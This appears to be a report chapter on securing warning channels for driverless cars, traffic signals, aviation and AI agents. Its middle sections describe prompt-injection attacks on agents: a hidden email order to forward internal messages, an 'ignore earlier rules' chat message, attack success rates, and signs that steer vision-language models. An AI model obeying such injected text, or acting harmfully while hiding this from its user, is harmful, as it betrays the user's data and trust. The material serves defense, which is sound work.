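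The remedy covers only the kind of event that Waymo's engineers have prepared for. A flood or an earthquake would raise different questions, which a more general tool could handle by letting a supervisor turn any repeated answer into an area-wide advisory. Smith points out that a blackout that also took down the wireless networks would cut the cars off from assistants. The cars would also miss the advisory unless it had reached them before the networks failed.

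### The emergency line

City dispatchers also had trouble reaching Waymo during the blackout. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, said they called the company's first-responder line 31 times, and one employee was on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive, who had the cars removed, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

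Waymo apologized for the delays and, by SFCTA's account, attributed slow answers on this line partly to the surge in requests from cars. An emergency line should not depend on how busy the staff who assist the cars are, since officials will need it most when the cars are in trouble. A company can prevent that dependence by reserving some staff for officials, even when hundreds of cars are waiting. California's 30-second limit for answering such calls, which took effect after the blackout, is hard to meet without reserved staff.

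A company can also learn from these calls what its cars have not reported. At an emergency in Austin, four or five Waymo cars held up ambulances and did not respond to several minutes of hand signals. The cars moved after responders contacted remote assistance, the Austin Chronicle reported. The person who answers must therefore be able to move a car or alert someone who can.

A company can rehearse for the next emergency by replaying the requests of 20 December to a normal evening shift, with calls from dispatchers mixed in. It should record the longest waits as well as the average, because 99 waits of five seconds and one of 53 minutes average about 37 seconds. The rehearsal should also include a few school buses loading passengers, to test whether assistants still spot the stop arms when hundreds of other cars are waiting.

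## Protecting the channel from false and abusive messages

A channel that lets a fire department clear a street can also carry false messages from a prankster or a dishonest official. Four threats need different defenses:

| Threat | Example | What authentication does |
|---|---|---|
| **An outsider forges a message** | Someone posing as the road agency announces a closure on Route 9. | Stops it, unless the outsider has stolen a key or password |
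| **A genuine sender lies** | A contractor reports a closure where nobody is working, in order to bill for it. | Shows who lied |
| **A genuine sender errs** | A supervisor enters "southbound" for a northbound closure. | Shows whom to ask for a correction |
| **An authorized person misuses a power** | An official orders cars off a street for a reason the law does not allow. | Shows who gave the order, if someone keeps a record |

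Authentication means checking who sent a message and whether anyone altered it. A lie or a mistake from a genuine sender passes this check, but the check is still necessary for judging a source's reliability. An operator can measure a contractor's hit rate and false-alarm rate only if the reports in the contractor's name come from the contractor. Otherwise, an outsider could ruin a good source's record or use its reputation to make a lie believable.

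### How a car checks a signed message

The roadside unit in the Route 9 example adds a digital signature to its broadcast. The signature depends on two linked numbers, a private key that the unit keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The check works as follows:

1. A certificate authority, which the cars already trust, gives the unit a certificate. This contains the unit's public key and states what kinds of messages the unit may send, where, and until what date.
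2. The unit uses its private key to compute a signature from the exact content of the message.
3. A car that receives the message uses the public key to check the signature. If someone has changed the closed lanes from 3 and 4 to 1 and 2, the check fails.
4. The car also checks that the certificate comes from a trusted authority, covers this kind of message in this area, has not expired, and is not on a list of revoked certificates.

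An attacker could record a genuine closure message on Tuesday and broadcast it again on Wednesday, and its signature would still be valid. The signed content has to include the time so that the car can reject old messages.

*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) describes the US design for issuing these certificates to vehicles and road equipment. V2X (vehicle-to-everything) covers V2I messages and messages between vehicles. The system also collects reports of misbehavior and revokes certificates. If several cars report that a roadside unit keeps announcing closures on open lanes, the system's operators can investigate and add the unit's certificate to the revocation list.

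Revoking a sender's certificate takes time. If the investigation lasts three days and cars download the revocation list once a day, they may accept the sender's false messages for four days. A car in an underground garage without a connection will keep accepting them until it gets the new list. Certificates that last only a few days limit the damage because the authority can decline to renew them. But a roadside unit that sends accurate messages can't renew its certificate if it loses its connection, so cars will stop accepting its messages when the certificate expires, perhaps during the storm that closed the road.

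Privacy protections make it harder to identify vehicles that send false messages. If a car signed every message with the same certificate, anyone with receivers along the road could follow its movements. Cars therefore switch between temporary certificates, which makes it harder for a receiver to link false messages from the same car.

### False data sent to traffic signals

Research on I-SIG, the Intelligent Traffic Signal System, shows that a properly signed message can still be false and cause harm. I-SIG uses data from connected vehicles to list those due to arrive at a junction and plan their green lights. A 2018 study found that false data from one vehicle could mislead this planning, and the false entry caused congestion, according to *A Blockchain-Based Architecture for Traffic Signal Control Systems* (2019). The study assumed that I-SIG used the certificate system, as *Evaluating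 Cybersecurity Risks of Cooperative Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic Environments* (2021) points out, so valid certificates did not prevent the attack.

One false vehicle can delay many real drivers. Suppose its data makes 20 cars at a junction wait an extra 20 seconds in each 90-second signal cycle. Over the 40 cycles in an hour, the drivers lose a total of about 4.4 hours.

Plausibility checks can catch some false messages that have valid signatures. The signal's software can check whether a car could have covered the distance since its last message, whether two cars claim to occupy the same spot, and whether the strength of the radio signal fits the claimed distance. These checks work well against impossible claims, but a nonexistent car reported at an ordinary speed is harder to catch. The ramp-merging paper presents two attacks that consistency checks hardly detect.

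Checking data also takes computing time. According to the 2019 paper, I-SIG's controller usually has five to seven seconds to process its data, and too little computing power to validate it in that time. A separate computer could do the checking, or a sensor in the pavement could confirm that a car is really there. The city can also cap how long any vehicle's data may extend a green light. This limits the harm from false data that passes every check, but makes the signal somewhat less efficient when the data is true.

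Keeping the control software secret is a weaker defense. In *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*, Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who has no access to I-SIG's control logic but learns a substitute model of it and uses that model to choose false data.

Software can similarly check a closure notice by verifying that the ramp exists, that the contractor has a permit to work there, and that no car has driven through since the work supposedly started. A person should review any notice that fails, because the error may be in the permit database.

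### Fake users on Waze

Navigation services such as Waze get traffic data from their users' phones. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015) examined the effects of Sybil devices, which are programs that look like separate phones to the service. The researchers called such devices on Waze "ghost riders".

In experiments, fake devices could report congestion, accidents and police activity that did not exist, and a large group of them could outweigh the reports of real users. The fake devices could also secretly follow individual drivers through the day, including on trips to work, shops and home. A weakness in a warning channel can therefore harm the people who contribute to it as well as those who rely on it.

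Invented figures show how numbers defeat a simple average. Suppose 20 real phones on a freeway report 60 mph and a group of fake ones reports 5 mph:

| Fake phones | Average speed | Median speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 mph | 60 mph |
| 10 | 42 mph | 60 mph |
| 80 | 16 mph | 5 mph |

The median, or middle value, of the phones' reports withstands a minority of fake phones but fails once they are the majority. Asking every user to register helps only if opening a second account is difficult, because one person could otherwise control 80 accounts that each pass a password check.

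A traffic service should count reports from 80 accounts controlled by one person as a single report, as it would copies of one report. It can give more weight to reports from phones with evidence that they were physically near other phones, which is difficult for a program on a server to fake. It can also compare reports with roadside sensors before it diverts traffic.

### False signals and voices in aviation

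Aviation still relies on several channels that do not identify the sender. A voice on an air traffic frequency carries no signature, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can pose as the controller. In September 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the FAA had not completed the risk assessments needed to address forged and jammed signals, and could not detect all such threats in real time. *US aircraft communications with FAA ‘incredibly insecure,’ senator says* (Shepardson, 2026) quotes Senator Ron Wyden's conclusion that the technology "can be intercepted, impersonated, and jammed".

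Sending text instead of speech does not solve this. Bureaucracy Times' *The FAA Knows Someone Could Fake Its Air Traffic Instructions* (2026) reports that GAO found two text systems have no authentication: ACARS, which airlines use to exchange short messages with their aircraft, and CPDLC, which controllers use to send instructions to pilots.

False satellite-navigation signals are already in use. A security executive quoted by ClearanceJobs (2026) said aircraft face them in the Eastern Mediterranean, the Black Sea and the Persian Gulf. The executive's company sells aviation security, so there is reason to be cautious about the claimed scale of the problem. An aircraft that accepts a false signal may calculate the wrong position, and its ground-proximity system may then warn of a mountain that is not there. Crews who hear many false warnings may respond more slowly to a real one.

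Reading instructions back aloud gives pilots some protection against false radio instructions. A controller who hears a pilot accept an instruction that nobody in the control room gave can object at once. This fails if the controller cannot hear the reply or the frequency is busy, as it was at Überlingen. An autonomous aircraft that accepts spoken instructions should also read them back and compare them with its flight plan and its own data on nearby traffic. If it uses satellite navigation, it needs a second way to estimate its position, such as motion sensors or ground radio beacons.

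### Why an AI agent confuses data with instructions

For a tool-using agent, forgery can take the form of prompt injection. Anthropic gives an example in its September 2026 system card (a safety report) for Claude Fable 5.1. An email contains hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. The user asks only for a summary of the inbox, but if the attack succeeds, the agent forwards the messages as if the user had requested it.

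Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. A well-built payroll program receives an employee's name through a route reserved for data, so it never executes a database command that somebody types into the name field. A language model, however, receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of an email as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give the parts different authority, but the same network processes them all, with no guarantee that it will treat the email only as data. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions".

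This is awkward for a human input channel because outside text is supposed to change what the agent does. Suppose the payroll agent reads a message in a team chat telling it to ignore its earlier rules and change the database now. A model trained to disregard instructions in tool results should resist that message. Another message says, "Payroll finished early, at 15:20." It contains no instruction, but if it is false and the agent believes it, the payroll is damaged just the same. An agent that resists prompt injection can therefore still be misled by a lie, so it needs to check whether the job has finished.

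### How often prompt injection succeeds

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public contest covered here, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

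A model can have a low attack success rate per attempt and still be vulnerable in many scenarios. Participants found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. Successes also rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so attackers gained by persisting. Some attacks worked across 21 scenarios and nine models with only small changes in wording, so customers cannot assume that switching suppliers will protect them.

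The contest made attacks easier in some ways. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker usually has to guess. But participants had to succeed with a single message and could not respond to what the agent did. Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit for single-message attacks, rather than an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice.

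The models in the contest date from 2025. Gray Swan, the security company that ran it, has since built a benchmark from attacks that worked across several models. Anthropic reports how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

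The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic chose which results to publish. The Claude models ran without safeguards specific to prompt injection, although other filters sometimes passed a task to an older Claude model. Anthropic could not say whether the other developers' models had extra protection.

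These rates depend heavily on how old the attacks are. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% and Fable 5 had a rate of 2.8% after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder. Both rates more than doubled in the later results, which included nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks. The enabled filters had also changed, but the new attacks are the more likely cause, since Fable 5 did slightly better when a filter passed its task to the older model. Builders should therefore check when a benchmark was last updated with new attacks before relying on its score.

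How often attacks succeed also depends on what the agent can do. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with a mouse and keyboard, an attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Added safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

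If each attempt had an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 17.8%, this gives 86% after ten attempts, but the measured rate was still below that after 200. Repeated attacks evidently succeed quickly in some scenarios and keep failing in others. An operator who knows which tasks are vulnerable can put a person in charge of those and leave the rest to the agent.

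Other results come from different attacks and tasks, so they do not belong on the same scale:

- **OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6.** Attacks typed directly into a chat succeeded about 0.05% of the time, while those that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded 2.94% to 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The higher rates are the relevant ones for warnings that an agent reads in email or chat. OpenAI describes its later model GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.
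- **Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 5.** No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, The Decoder reports. Even if those scenarios are typical of real attacks, a clean record over 129 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.
- **An independent benchmark.** *INFUSE* (2026) tested a mix of older and newer models without added defenses. A grading model judged that 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised, and a programmed check put the figure at 15.4%.

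*INFUSE* also measured how attacks affect an agent's ordinary work. GPT-4o-mini, an old model, completed 77.5% of its tasks without an attack and 62.6% with one, as judged by the grading model. Injected text can cause an agent to fail to deliver a warning even if the agent never does what the attacker wanted.

The newest models are much harder to mislead than those of 2025. But for an agent that reads thousands of outside messages a day, even a 0.1% attack success rate is too high if one successful attack could erase a database. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Builders should therefore plan for an occasional successful attack.

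### Signs that mislead cameras

A robot that can read may also follow instructions written in its surroundings. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) gave a vision-language model edited pictures of real streets and asked it to plan a drive. In one picture, a roadside advertisement read "TURN RIGHT", and the model chose to turn right although the user had told it to drive ahead. In another, a model of the same kind chose to drive ahead despite a "Road Closed" sign.

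Telling the model to ignore all written text would prevent the first error but make the second more likely. Instead, the paper's defense first checks whether a sign is relevant to driving. With this defense, the car ignored the advertisement and stopped for the closure. These are illustrative cases with edited pictures, so they do not show how often a car on a real road would make either mistake.

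The paper also repeated an earlier attack on a drone choosing where to make an emergency landing. Text in the scene led the unprotected model to pick an unsafe rooftop. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) considers how printed notices, appliance labels and wall signs could give indoor robots false instructions. The experiment added the text directly to the robot's observations, so it tests how the language model treats the words rather than whether a camera can read them.

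Road signs have no digital signature, and workers could not do their jobs if every cone needed one. A car can check a sign's shape, color and position against official designs, and compare its message with the map and the road-closure feed. If a "Road Closed" sign looks genuine but the closure is not in the feed, the car should still treat the road as closed, since the feed may be late.

### Which defense stops what

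No single defense handles all four threats, and each has its own cost:

| Defense | What it does best | What gets past it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separating trusted instructions from untrusted data** | Stops a message from giving orders it has no authority to give | False facts | Some useful detail is lost |
| **Limiting what a message can trigger** | Caps the harm from forgeries, lies, mistakes and misuse | Harm within the limit | Real emergencies may need more than the limit allows |
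| **Confirming by a second route** | Exposes forgeries and many mistakes | Anything that corrupts both routes | Delay |
| **Expiry** | Ends the effect of forgotten, repeated or false messages | Harm before the message expires | Someone must renew true warnings |
| **Logs** | Expose lies and misuse afterwards | Harm that is already done | Storage, privacy and staff time |

Separation works best when the part that reads outside text cannot act. For a road warning, a language model with no tools can read a contractor's email and fill in a form with the road, direction, lanes, start and end. Ordinary software then checks that the road exists and the times make sense, and passes only the form to the route planner. If the email also contains an order to send every car to one street, the order is left out because the form has no field for it. Free-text fields such as "comments" need care because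 they can still carry instructions.

Dziemian and colleagues recommend this general approach, which keeps untrusted text away from the software that chooses actions. However, the form can't ensure that a reported closure is real, because a contractor who lies about lanes 3 and 4 can still fill in every field in the correct format.

Anthropic's Claude Code checks tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, and it also blocks potentially dangerous actions. The second defense adds little if the same attacks get past both, so a builder should test the two together, using attacks that have already gotten past one of them.

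A second route for checking a message must be independent of the sender. If someone texts a fleet operator that a bridge is closed, calling the number in the text may only reach the same person. The operator should call the road agency on a number it already has.

Expiry and limits are useful because they do not depend on recognizing an attack. A false closure that ends after 30 minutes and affects one ramp does little harm even if every other defense fails. The log should store the original message, the result of each authentication check, what the system did, and who confirmed or overruled it. The program that reads outside messages should not be able to edit the log, or a successful attacker could erase the evidence.

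### Letting unverified messages only add caution

Many of these difficulties seem avoidable if unverified messages are allowed to make a system more careful but never less careful. A car would plan a detour after an anonymous report that a ramp had closed, but would ignore an anonymous report that it had reopened. This rule blocks the most direct harms, such as a false message sending a car into a lane where people are working.

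The rule also lets anyone stop the cars. Consider two false messages to an invented fleet of 800 vehicles:

| False message | Effect | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| "The ramp at exit 12 is closed." | 40 cars take a two-minute detour | 80 car-minutes |
| "All cars must stop immediately." | 800 cars stop for 15 minutes | 12,000 car-minutes |

Both messages add caution, but the second causes 150 times as much delay, even before counting the traffic behind the stopped cars. The stopped cars may also endanger others, as when stationary Waymo vehicles blocked firefighters during the San Francisco blackout. A car told to stop on a railroad crossing, or during a wildfire evacuation, would be safer if it kept moving.

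A better rule lets an unverified message trigger only caution that is small, local and brief:

| Unverified message | Allowed at once | Needs confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| **A ramp is closed** | Nearby cars avoid it for 15 minutes | Closing it to the fleet all night |
| **A child is walking on the freeway** | Approaching cars slow down and look | Closing the freeway to the fleet |
| **A ramp has reopened** | The operator checks | Using the ramp |
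| **The whole fleet must stop** | A supervisor gets an urgent alert | Stopping the fleet |

An attacker could get around these limits by sending many small messages, so the operator should also limit their combined effect. For example, a 5% limit would let unverified messages divert at most 40 of the 800 cars at a time. When reports reach that limit, a person should review them quickly, because a real earthquake would also produce dozens of warnings at once.

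Waiting for confirmation delays the response to a genuine message. In California, a genuine geofencing order could arrive as a text from an unfamiliar phone, and the company would have only two minutes to act on it. The company could immediately direct nearby cars to avoid the area while an employee calls the dispatch center on a known number. If the center has no record of the order, the employee can cancel it. Agreeing on a code or secure account beforehand makes confirmation faster and a forged text less likely to clear a street, even briefly.

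The same reasoning applies to software agents. Anyone in the team chat might be allowed to delay the database change for ten minutes, while only the payroll team could block it until 18:00. Otherwise, one person could keep postponing a necessary security repair by repeating that payroll was running.

### When an authority misuses the channel

Authentication confirms that an order to move vehicles comes from an authorized official, but the official may have no proper reason for it. For example, a police commander who wants fewer people to attend a march could send a geofencing message covering the streets around it, although there is no emergency. Driverless taxis would then be unable to take people to the march, and people who depend on the taxis because of a disability might be unable to attend.

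California's law, as reproduced by FindLaw, limits these messages to orders given "because of an emergency". A march announced a week ahead does not count as an emergency, and neither does a planned ramp closure. A fire or a crowd crush during the march could still justify a message. The law is harder to apply when a commander expects violence but has seen none.

Official descriptions of the power are less strict than the law. The California DMV's announcement refers to restricted areas "in response to a public safety issue", and many planned events raise a public safety issue. Officials and companies should train staff on the wording of the law, since a dispatcher who knows only the announcement could misuse the power in good faith. The law's list of officials who may send messages is also open-ended, because it "includes, but is not limited to" the roles it names. A city can reduce the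 risk of misuse by keeping its own list of people with access.

The regulations also limit how long a closure lasts. An earlier version would have barred driverless cars from an area until the agency that sent the message allowed them back. Under the modified text from the California DMV (2026), a closure lasts for the initial period the official specifies, or for an extended one. The department explains in its statement of reasons that it made the change to match the law, after commenters objected that the draft went beyond it.

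The earlier wording would have let a forgotten or abusive closure last indefinitely. Now a closure ends unless an official extends it, and each extension is a decision that somebody can later question. But an official acting in bad faith can still impose a closure for the few hours a march lasts, set a long initial period, or extend the closure repeatedly.

The company is poorly placed to prevent misuse because it has to act quickly and usually cannot see whether there is an emergency. If employees had to judge the reason for each message, they might delay a genuine evacuation. It is more practical for the company to comply, record the order, and question it afterwards.

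That makes records the main safeguard. The law does not require anyone to publish them, but a city could require its own officials to include an incident number and a short reason in every message. The company would keep each message with its area, start time, any extensions and actual end time. Someone outside the sending agency could then compare the messages with the city's emergency calls every month.

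A message with no matching call would need an explanation, although the official may have reported a fire in person. A zone that follows a parade route exactly, or that an official sent hours before the supposed emergency, would deserve a closer look. The city could publish the times, areas and reasons after each emergency, leaving out names and addresses that would expose someone who had called for help.
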